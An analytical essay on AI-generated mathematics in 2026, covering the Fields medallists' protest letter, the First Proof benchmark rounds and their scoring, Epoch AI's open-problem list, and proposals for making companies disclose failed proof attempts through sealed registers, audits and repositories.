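On September 11, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, made a broader case against the companies in a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that using open problems as benchmarks damages the field. They see solving a problem as a proxy for understanding, and warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also pointed out that supervisors often choose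 problems to develop a student's skills. A company that solves such a problem takes away part of the student's training as well as the credit.

Tao's signature was notable because he had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. More than 7,200 people had signed by September 16. The medallists said that companies often rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or references to earlier work. They did not ask for lists of targets or failures, and their complaint would still apply to a company that published them.

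Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but disagrees that understanding is its only proper goal. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means of doing so, to those who want understanding and use problems to reach it. He didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. His spectrum also suggests that problem-solvers have the most to lose from scooping, because a published proof may take away their reason for working on a problem, while it gives people who want to understand the subject new material to study.

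Something similar happened to Gowers, whose group in Cambridge has tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without insights from that research, and he writes that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. He had always known this might happen and still thinks the work is worth doing.

He also tells a story that complicates the medallists' point about training. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, not knowing that Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. The existing solution did his education no harm, partly because he hadn't heard of it. A beginner can learn plenty from a solved problem, but a doctoral student has to produce something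 new and so has much more need to know what others have done.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply appears in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He grants that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to the first person to solve a difficult problem, but he argues that technology has made many valuable skills obsolete. Finding longitude at sea once attracted enormous effort and large rewards, and nobody now regrets the convenience of GPS. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he thinks we have learned something about those problems.

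This is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve prizes for their own sake, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a project today. Sailors could switch to GPS once it was available and worked. Machines have so far made the old skill obsolete for perhaps a tenth of serious open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians can't tell which tenth.

Lior Pachter, who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, objected to the medallists' claim that mathematicians nurture students and ideas "with great care". In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees that the companies' goals are misaligned with understanding, but argues that the profession's goals are too. Karen Uhlenbeck, later the first woman to win the Abel Prize, was told when job hunting that people did not hire women. Berkeley used a rule against nepotism to keep Julia Robinson, whose work was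 central to Hilbert's tenth problem, from teaching mathematics for decades. Unpredictable scooping would make a career that was never safe or fair for many people even less secure, so its harm should not be measured against an idealised past.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the second of two responses, blames the way university departments judge people by counting papers and citations. Every young mathematician hears "publish or perish". He thinks it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently, and he regrets that 25 Fields medallists missed the chance to demand a change.

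Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. Someone whom a model beat to a proof could then still earn substantial credit by making the model's proof understandable. Because finishing second would be worth more, researchers would also feel less pressure to choose short projects, even if AI solved just as many problems. This protection would last only as long as people explained proofs better than models do.

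## First Proof: problems fixed before the models are run

Outsiders can measure a model's success rate without waiting for its developer to disclose failures. They have to choose the problems themselves, make sure the model tries all of them, and report every result. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians began such a project, First Proof, which has since completed three rounds of ten problems each.

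For the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not published the answers. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a theorem. These questions avoid two difficulties of testing models on the Erdős problems. A model shouldn't be able to pass by finding an old paper, and a failure can't mean that the question was impossible, because every question is known to have a short answer.

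### How far it resembles preregistration

First Proof's organisers commit to a list of problems in advance, much as researchers who preregister a study commit to a hypothesis. From the second round on, they also fixed the test conditions and grading scale in advance, and they published every answer with its grade. As with Registered Reports, they committed to publishing before anyone knew the results. A developer can't leave out the problems its model failed to solve, because it doesn't choose the problems or write the report.

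The comparison is imperfect, in part because the organisers looked at AI results before they settled the list of problems. In the first round they tested about 20 questions on leading models and kept ten, partly to find the limit of what the models could do. Before the second round, the contributors tried their candidate problems on several models, which solved none of the ten on the final list. The success rates therefore apply to lemmas that slightly weaker models had already failed to prove, and would probably be higher for lemmas in general.

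Second, the commitment binds the organisers but not the developers. A company can test its model privately on similar problems and stay out if the results look poor. Google DeepMind did well in the first round but had no system of its own in the second or third.

### February: two, three or eight out of ten

The organisers posted the questions with encrypted answers on February 5 and released the answers about a week later. In their own trials, they gave each question to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think using two prompts, one of which discouraged searching the internet. They commented on the best answer to each question, and two of the ten were correct. This counts a problem as solved if any of about four runs succeeded. The success rate per run was lower, since some of the other answers to the ninth question were wrong.

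Neither success was entirely original. The ninth question was a close variant of a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024. On the tenth, the AI's method was more efficient than the one Tamara Kolda had prepared, but Kolda then found the AI's main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. Martin Hairer's website already contained a brief sketch of the proof for the first question, which ChatGPT cited as if it were a detailed proof.

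During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built systems in which several models checked each other's work. These systems solved only one more problem, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much better with their internal systems and posted answers to all ten.

These claims changed as experts read the proofs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six of the company's answers had "a high chance of being correct". By the time Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* appeared, mathematicians had found possible holes in at least one of them, and the count later fell to five. DeepMind's Aletheia, the agent from the Erdős sweep, seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies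 had solved as many as eight problems, at least in part. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

It was hard to tell why the companies had solved eight problems and the public three. The companies may have had stronger models, better software around the models, more runs, or help from mathematicians. OpenAI said its models had worked with "expert feedback" during a weeklong sprint. Google said there had been "absolutely no human intervention", but the organisers could not verify this.

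Even choosing which proof to post can be a large human contribution. If a model writes ten proofs and an expert posts the only correct one, the model looks far more reliable than it is.

### June: the organisers run the systems

In the second round the organisers ran everything themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules, most of which address a specific weakness of the first round.

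| Weakness in February | Rule in June |
|---|---|
| Participants could make any number of runs and post the best answer | The organisers ran each system once, with a 24-hour limit, and accepted one answer per problem |
| Nobody could verify claims about human help | Nobody could interact with a system after it started, and the organisers published its logs |
| Companies used models that others could not test | Systems could use only models open to the public on May 28, and any added software had to be released |
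| The cost of a success was unknown | Systems had to log their use of computing, and the organisers published the costs |
| Online discussion settled which proofs were correct | Two or three experts graded each answer without knowing which system wrote it |

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times to break up a problem and check the work. Academic teams built ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). A harness may generate many candidate proofs and select one, but it must do so without an expert's help, and the published cost includes the rejected candidates.

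The referees rated each answer as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two grades counted as a pass.

| System | Problems passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the score of the best system, ProofCouncil, at "six or seven", because errors on OpenAI's servers had stopped it from producing an answer to Problem 6. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on which ProofCouncil mainly relied, gave an essentially flawless proof of that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all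 the others. Under the rules, its score was still six. In October the organisers wrote that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in June, reaching nine, which implies that they were now counting its June score as seven.

Before the test, the contributors recorded how hard their problems were, but their estimates poorly predicted what AI could do. Problem 6 had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT proved it for $11. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT's answer cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem that does not appear there and is essentially the statement to be proved.

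Before the test, Richard Schwartz wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution to Problem 2 that did not resemble his own work. Three systems solved it, all by adapting a proof he had published, and two of them did not cite it. Because he had set his standard in advance, nobody could suspect him of making it stricter afterwards.

### What six out of ten can establish

Ten problems are a small sample. If we treat them as a random draw from a large population of similar lemmas, the Wilson interval gives a range for the success rate in that population. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, its limits are

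[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. ProofCouncil's result is therefore compatible with a system that fails on two-thirds of such problems and with one that solves four-fifths. Counting Problem 6 as a pass moves the interval to between 40% and 89%. The calculation covers only the luck of which problems came up. The organisers chose the problems for balance across fields and difficulty, so the sample wasn't really random.

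A test would need about 90 problems to narrow the margin of error to ten percentage points either way. The June test needed 30 referees for ten problems, so 90 problems would need about 270 referees.

A fixed list makes systems easier to compare because they all face the same problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares its harness with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the nine problems both answered. The harness passed six and ChatGPT passed four of those six, so their results differed on two problems. Even if the systems were equally good, one of them would win both of these disagreements half the time. The two extra passes cost about $3,080 more in computing.

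### How much depends on the referees

Expert referees are much better judges than an online discussion, but their grades are still partly subjective. To get a set of proofs with reliable grades, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) dropped one system whose answers were full of errors, then kept only the 16 of the remaining 29 proofs on which the referees agreed.

Some disagreements between referees didn't affect the score. On ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and another found the proof essentially flawless, and both verdicts count as a pass. The line between minor and major revisions matters more. The organisers told referees to call an error minor only if they were so confident an expert could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

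An answer can also pass without being complete. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The contributors had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil showed that it fails for nearly every p between 1/3 and 1, and proved that it holds for two families of smaller values, 1/k and 2/k. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged the mathematics new and correct, although the full question is still open.

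A correct answer passed even if its writing or citations were bad. For example, referees agreed that the UCLA system's answer to Problem 7 was correct but too poorly written to publish, and it still passed with minor revisions.

### October: nine out of ten

The third round followed four months later. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only a prompt, had solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. Costs had fallen to $1,888 and $36 respectively, while the page limit for the problems' human proofs had risen from eight in June to 12.

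The organisers also began giving negative marks for wrong answers. A system that left a problem blank, or labelled its result as partial, scored zero for correctness. In the earlier rounds, systems were not penalised for submitting confident but wrong proofs, although an expert had to spend time finding the errors. Siege, an Anthropic harness built on Claude Opus 5.5, left some problems blank and passed three.

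*From Solvers to Research* reports the other scores as four for MerLean and zero for Humanize. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra, so a harness can do worse than the model it is built on. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Humanize cost about $2,000, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the two models the organisers had tried in February.

The survey also warns against pooling the second and third rounds into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. The interval for a score of nine out of ten is 60% to 98%, which overlaps with the interval for June. ProofCouncil very probably improved, since it was using stronger models, but we can't determine by how much from the two scores.

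### What the design leaves out

First Proof accepts only models that the public can use. This lets outsiders verify the results, but it also excludes the strongest models. The organisers tested GPT-6 Astra and the other systems between October 2 and 5. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from a model that was ineligible because the public could not use it. First Proof's scores therefore measure the abilities of models that mathematicians can buy, which may be months behind those of a developer's unreleased models.

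Success on short, known proofs is also weak evidence of success on famous open problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of First Proof's October problems, but a pre-release version had resolved only 3% of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that First Proof's problems may not be hard enough for current systems. Every October problem was solved by at least one system, which supports their view. They also note that the organisers must repeat the refereeing for every new system. Donations from OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for this, but they come without conditions, and none of the money went to the editorial board in June.

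Each set of problems works properly as a test only once, before its solutions are published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems after the organisers had published the problems and their solutions. The paper used its own grading criterion, with a model checking nine of the proofs, and counted a partial answer to Problem 3 as the tenth pass. Ansatz may well be better than the systems tested in June, but its score of ten is not directly comparable with ProofCouncil's six because the tests were different.

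The organisers plan a fourth round for the first half of January 2027, with separate tests for open-weight and frontier systems.

### Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems

Epoch AI took a different approach with FrontierMath: Open Problems. The collection had grown to 50 problems by July 2026, all of them unsolved when they were added. Each comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI runs leading models four times on each problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run. No referee has to read hundreds of failed answers, so testing a new model on the whole list takes little human effort.

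This works only when a computer can check the solution, such as a particular graph or polynomial, but most open problems ask for a general proof. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution, so even a perfect model might fail on five to 20 of them. A model that solved five would have solved 10% of the list, but 11% to 17% of the solvable problems. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this collection, and it retires problems once they are solved.

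Epoch AI's *Open Problems* (2026) records other changes to the list in a public log. In July Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. In September it removed another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. In *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI had celebrated a solution to a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and congratulated Barreto and Price, the pair who had worked on the Erdős problems. It later removed that problem too, because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough. Each removal may be reasonable, but someone who counts only the current problems will miss a success as well as several failures.

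Since June 27, Epoch AI has also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on the website, though visitors can still see which problems AI has solved. As of the latest log, OpenAI was the only organisation that had bought access to the verifiers. A company with a verifier can check any number of candidate solutions in private and announce only the one that passes, so a public list of problems doesn't by itself prevent companies from hiding failed attempts.

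Epoch AI keeps clearer records for its Erdős benchmark, listing its official runs, its own additional attempts and outside solutions separately. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures on Adamczewski and Bloom's list, many of them in OpenAI's October release. That is a quarter of the list in about three months, but it is not any model's success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts the outside solvers made.

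## Rules proposed for reporting failed attempts

First Proof and Epoch AI can test only the models that developers let them use. Outsiders know only what a company tells them about the failures of a model it keeps private. On September 29, 2026, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), nine mathematicians set out what companies should disclose. The rules had their first test a week later, when OpenAI released its 372 results.

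### The advisory group

AGMAI is short for the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Its members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal, and Srivastava helps organise First Proof. They don't all agree about AI companies. Hairer signed the medallists' letter of September 11, while Gowers explained publicly why he hadn't.

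The group formed after OpenAI approached some of the nine about an advisory board, which Hairer describes as the company's response to the medallists' letter. The mathematicians kept the group independent, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical and legal support. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

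Hairer acknowledges that the nine are not a representative sample of mathematicians and that AI companies can ignore their advice, and he thinks it would be naive to expect the companies not to spin it. He joined anyway because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better are in a poor position to complain. Jerome Buzzi, commenting under Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards.

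Before writing the rules, AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received over 600 replies in about a week. The survey was about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected, so the survey is decent evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted that month but doesn't establish a consensus in the field.

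### What the rules ask for

AGMAI's first request is the one companies are least likely to grant: "we ask them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models." If they agreed, hidden failures would be much less of a problem, because anyone could test the same model on the same mathematics and count its failures. The other recommendations are for companies that continue this testing.

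AGMAI asks only for the traditional steps of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks when a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it. The new rules cover results that nobody understands yet. For each one, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. It should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem.

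A company that releases many results at once should add a document covering all of them. The document should explain how the company chose the problems and report how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to disclose more in August, when it published ten results without the number of attempts. The rules would have made less difference to the unit distance proof in May, because they require a count of failures only for batches, and OpenAI released that proof alone. The company did explain that it came to use AI on the problem while evaluating the model on a collection of Erdős problems. It could arguably have met AGMAI's standard without revealing the size of that collection.

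The unit distance proof might also have been exempt from the new rules, because outside mathematicians had checked it and written a companion paper. Traditional norms would then apply, and those have never required anyone to report failures. A company with enough mathematicians on staff could have one of them study each success and take responsibility for it, and would then not have to report how many attempts failed.

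AGMAI's request about cost is also incomplete because it covers only the released results, while the cost per success should include failed attempts. A company could fill this gap by also reporting the total computing used for the whole batch, as OpenAI did for its September search around the Millennium problems.

The rules also require only the number of failures, not the list of problems that a student choosing a thesis topic would need.

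### How OpenAI's October release measures up

OpenAI wrote that it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on the public recommendations. The table compares the release with the requests that affect what readers can learn about selection.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended the practice and continued | Not met |
| Name the model | Identified it only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
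| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for ten results | Partly met |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for the same ten results | Partly met |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Partly met |
| Explain how it chose the problems | Gave no explanation in its announcement | Not met |
| Report failures on comparable problems | Reported about 4,000 attempts in total, without grouping them by difficulty | Partly met |
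| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository | Not met |

The rules rated "partly met" were met to very different degrees. The most useful disclosure in the release is the number of attempts, which Ursula Martin had found missing in May. Disclosure of prompts has barely started, with prompts published for ten of 372 results, or fewer than 3%.

A partial disclosure can also bring back the bias it was meant to remove. If a company shows its model's reasoning for only ten results, readers need to know how it picked the ten. Picking the clearest or most impressive cases would make the model's usual work look better than it is, which picking at random would avoid. Leech and colleagues also object to calling these documents "reasoning traces", since they are compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

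Compute use is also hard to report in a consistent unit. Leech and colleagues tried to convert three hours of ChatGPT Pro into tokens and could only narrow the figure to between one million and 20 million. OpenAI knows the actual number for each result and could have published it without revealing anything about how the model works.

OpenAI had disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, so Marcus (2026) overstated his case when he wrote, the day after the release, that "We know nothing about the failure rate" (*Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*). He had a stronger complaint about the procedure, asking whether the model wrote each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or worked iteratively. Without an answer, readers can calculate the success rate per problem tried but not per run.

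The harshest critics cared most about AGMAI's opening request. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's "central premise" and of showing total disregard for the norms of research. OpenAI did reject the request, but AGMAI wrote the rest of its recommendations for companies that would do so, and OpenAI followed some of those. Aaronson, who thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, pointed out that the association's members speak for themselves and not for the whole field.

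TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) sets the request against OpenAI's defence that it has to evaluate its internal models to develop tools for mathematicians. This is a reasonable argument for testing before release, since a developer needs to learn what a model can do, and the model can't have memorised a published answer to an open problem. But it isn't a reason to keep the list of failures private once the testing is over.

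### What clinical trial registration does

Medicine has a much older system for making missing results visible. Before a clinical trial begins, its sponsor registers it on a public website such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. The entry describes the treatment, the eligible patients, how many will take part, and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement the researchers will use to judge the treatment. Sponsors can change an entry later, but the site keeps the earlier versions with their dates. If the trial fails and the researchers never publish it, the entry stays online, so anyone can see that a result is missing.

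Trial registration became common when journals began to require it. In 2004 the editors of several leading medical journals announced that, starting in 2005, they would not publish new trials unless the sponsors had registered them before enrolling patients. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered trials at the start of that period and 22,714 at the end.

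Some evidence on how registration may affect published results comes from heart disease research. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals of 39% to 73% and 2% to 25% don't overlap.

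Registration could well have caused much of the drop. A large heart trial measures many things, and researchers who haven't named a primary outcome in advance can emphasise whichever improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome, and those trials could have looked positive if the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result.

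However, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of time, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and none of the earlier trials could have registered there in advance. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for some other explanations. For example, the later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to use a placebo, and industry co-sponsorship made no clear difference.

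Even if registration caused the whole drop, it would have done so mainly by making researchers define success in advance for trials that would have been published anyway. AI developers could similarly record in advance what would count as solving each problem, and whether special cases count, to protect themselves from suspicion that they lowered the standard afterwards.

Public registry entries matter more for failures that are never reported. But a clinical trial takes years, whereas an AI developer can try thousands of problems in days and would need software to register them. A public list of target problems could also start a race to solve them.

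### Sealed target lists

A developer could avoid that race by registering its targets in sealed form. Before starting, it would write one line for each problem, stating the exact problem, the model, the limit on computing and the standard for success. It would then deposit a cryptographic hash of each line in a dated public register. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the text, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. Anthropic published hashes for its unpatched security flaws, but it hashed only its successes. The developer would hash the whole list before it knew which problems the model would solve.

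Each line would also need a long random number, or an outsider could hash the wording of all 1,200 or so Erdős problems and see which hashes matched. Outsiders would then see immediately that the list had 4,000 lines, but not which problems were on it. On a date set in advance, the developer would publish the lines and the random numbers, and anyone could recalculate the hashes to check that nothing had changed.

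A sealed list of the problems being tried, with a set opening date, would have helped in September, when OpenAI announced more than 100 solved problems without naming them. Mathematicians would have known how many problems the model was trying and when they would learn the names, and rivals would not have learned which problems to work on.

A developer could cheat in several ways, such as by sealing ten lists and opening only the one with the best results. The keepers of the register can counter this by showing every unopened list next to the developer's name and flagging overdue ones, much as a trial registry keeps unreported trials visible.

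Running the model before sealing the list is harder to detect. A hash proves that a list existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show whether the developer had already tried the problems. Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems in secret and solves 372. It could then seal a list of those 372 and 1,000 of the failures, run the model again and announce a 27% success rate, and the hashes would all match.

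### Auditing the logs

An outside auditor could look for such hidden attempts in the company's computing records. The auditor would draw jobs at random, identify those in which a model worked on an open problem, and check whether each problem was on a registered list. If a share q of these jobs involved unlisted problems, checking n of them would reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

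If the company hid a tenth of its jobs, an auditor who sampled 30 would have a 96% chance of finding at least one hidden job. If it hid only 1%, the auditor would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance. Hiding most of the failures would therefore be risky even if the auditor checked only a few dozen jobs. The company could still hide a handful, but that would hardly change the success rate.

The sample has to come from complete records, such as those the company uses to allocate its computing hardware, because a log prepared for the auditor could omit the same attempts as the announcement. The auditor also needs a rule for separating attempts from training. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems to train their models. A company could describe a failed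 search as training. Counting every run on a problem that was publicly open at the time would largely prevent this.

An audit does not require a company to publish the names of the failed problems or the text of its prompts. The auditor could confirm a statement such as "4,000 problems, 5,200 runs, 372 published results" and keep the rest confidential. This would suit companies but leave outside researchers without the list of failures, so an audit works best together with a sealed list that the company later opens.

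### Counting comparable problems

With the phrase "comparable difficulty", AGMAI sensibly tries to stop companies from raising their success rates by adding thousands of easy exercises, and to avoid penalising them for failing to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody can reliably measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem. In First Proof's second round, even mathematicians who had solved the problems themselves were bad at predicting which ones AI would solve.

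A company would be tempted to judge difficulty after seeing the results. A problem that the model solved in three hours will look easier than one it couldn't solve, so the company could sincerely conclude that most of its failures were in a harder class. In OpenAI's October figures, the success rate is 9.3% with all 3,628 failures included. It would have been 17% if the company had counted only half of the failures as comparable, 29% with a quarter, and 51% with a tenth. All four rates would fit the wording of AGMAI's rule.

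The better approach is to report every attempt, grouped by categories that existed before the model ran. A company could group problems by source, field, or the year they were posed. Rankings of importance also work if they were published beforehand. None of these measures difficulty directly, but the company can't adjust them to suit the results.

AGMAI also leaves open what counts as trying a problem. Suppose a developer gives a model 40,000 problems for two minutes each, then picks the 4,000 that look most promising and spends three hours on each. If the model solves 372, its success rate is 9.3% of the problems it tried seriously but 0.9% of all the problems it screened. Screening adds about 1,300 hours of computing to the 12,000 spent on serious attempts, an increase of only 11%, yet counting the screened problems cuts the success rate by a factor of ten. Both rates are correct, but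 readers need to know about both stages to interpret either one.

### Prompts and trade secrets

Companies may resist publishing prompts because a good prompt, or the software that sends it, can be worth money to a competitor. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who led the work on the Leiden Declaration, sees such secrecy as a general problem and says AI proofs are often developed in secret because of their commercial value. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. The company announced in 2024 that AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a journal until more than a year later.

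OpenAI would have a hard time using this objection for most of its October results because, as Dent reported, each came from a single prompt. If the same generic prompt was used throughout, publishing it once would cover hundreds of results and probably reveal little. If the prompts included mathematical hints specific to each problem, readers would have more reason to ask for them, because whoever wrote the hints would deserve part of the credit.

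The number of prompts and runs matters more than the prompts' wording for judging how selectively results were reported. A company could keep a valuable prompt private for a while and still disclose that it tried 12 versions, ran each one five times and had a mathematician intervene twice. An auditor could hold the prompt until the company releases the model. Newer models will often have made the prompt obsolete by then, but a delayed release is still more useful to readers than none.

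### Who could enforce the rules

AGMAI can't force companies to do anything. Its influence comes from their desire for mathematicians' approval. OpenAI's October release suggests that this has some effect, since it disclosed the kind of number that the company had kept to itself in May. We can't tell how much of the change was due to AGMAI, because other mathematicians had also been criticizing OpenAI for months.

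A law would be stronger in principle, but medicine shows that it needs enforcement. The United States has required many trial sponsors to report results since 2007, normally within a year of completion, and regulators can fine those who don't. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%. Legislators had a strong reason to require reporting of trials, because missing results can lead doctors to give patients harmful or useless drugs. An overstated success rate in mathematics rarely threatens anyone's health, so a law about failed proofs seems unlikely.

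Journals have less power over AI companies than they had over drug researchers, because OpenAI can post 722 manuscripts on its own website and mathematicians will read them. But journals could still close one of the gaps in AGMAI's rules. When a mathematician who understands an AI-generated proof submits it to a journal in the usual way, the editor can ask how many problems the model tried and how many runs it made on the one being submitted.

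The Leiden Declaration asks authors to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. A working group of 16 developed the declaration after a conference in September 2025 and published it on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. The declaration doesn't specifically ask for failed attempts, but its request covers individual mathematicians as well as companies. Someone who used a public model to find one proof after 50 failed runs could report the failures in that section.

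The declaration also criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. It asks that collaborations between mathematicians and companies meet the standards expected of colleagues, and that employees and contributors be free to speak openly about corporate policies. That freedom could lead to more disclosure than another reporting form would, because the people who worked on a search know roughly how much of it failed.

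Repositories may be the best practical way to enforce these rules. AGMAI wants companies to deposit their results in scholarly archives that they don't control, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. OpenAI says it is still looking for a community-hosted repository for its October results. The managers of such an archive could ask every company that submits a batch to state the number of attempts, the number of runs and the total computing used. If a company refused, it would be better to accept its papers and print "number of attempts not disclosed" at the top of each one than to reject them, because rejection would keep correct theorems out of the archive.

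Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry endorsed repositories for AI-generated results at a Harvard meeting on October 22 and 23. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend new publication formats, including databases, and credit for people who build resources the field can use. Under such a system, a mathematician who maintained a good database of failed attempts could list it in a job application. That work now earns much less recognition than a theorem, which is one reason so few people do it.

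The participants also recommend giving credit for meaningful partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with it, and putting less emphasis on being the first to prove a result. This could reduce publication bias among human mathematicians too, by giving them a reason to write up approaches that only partly worked. For now, the participants suggest that departments consider accepting research statements from job applicants that leave out future plans. That would protect an applicant whose problem an AI might solve before the interview, but other mathematicians would know less about who is working on what.
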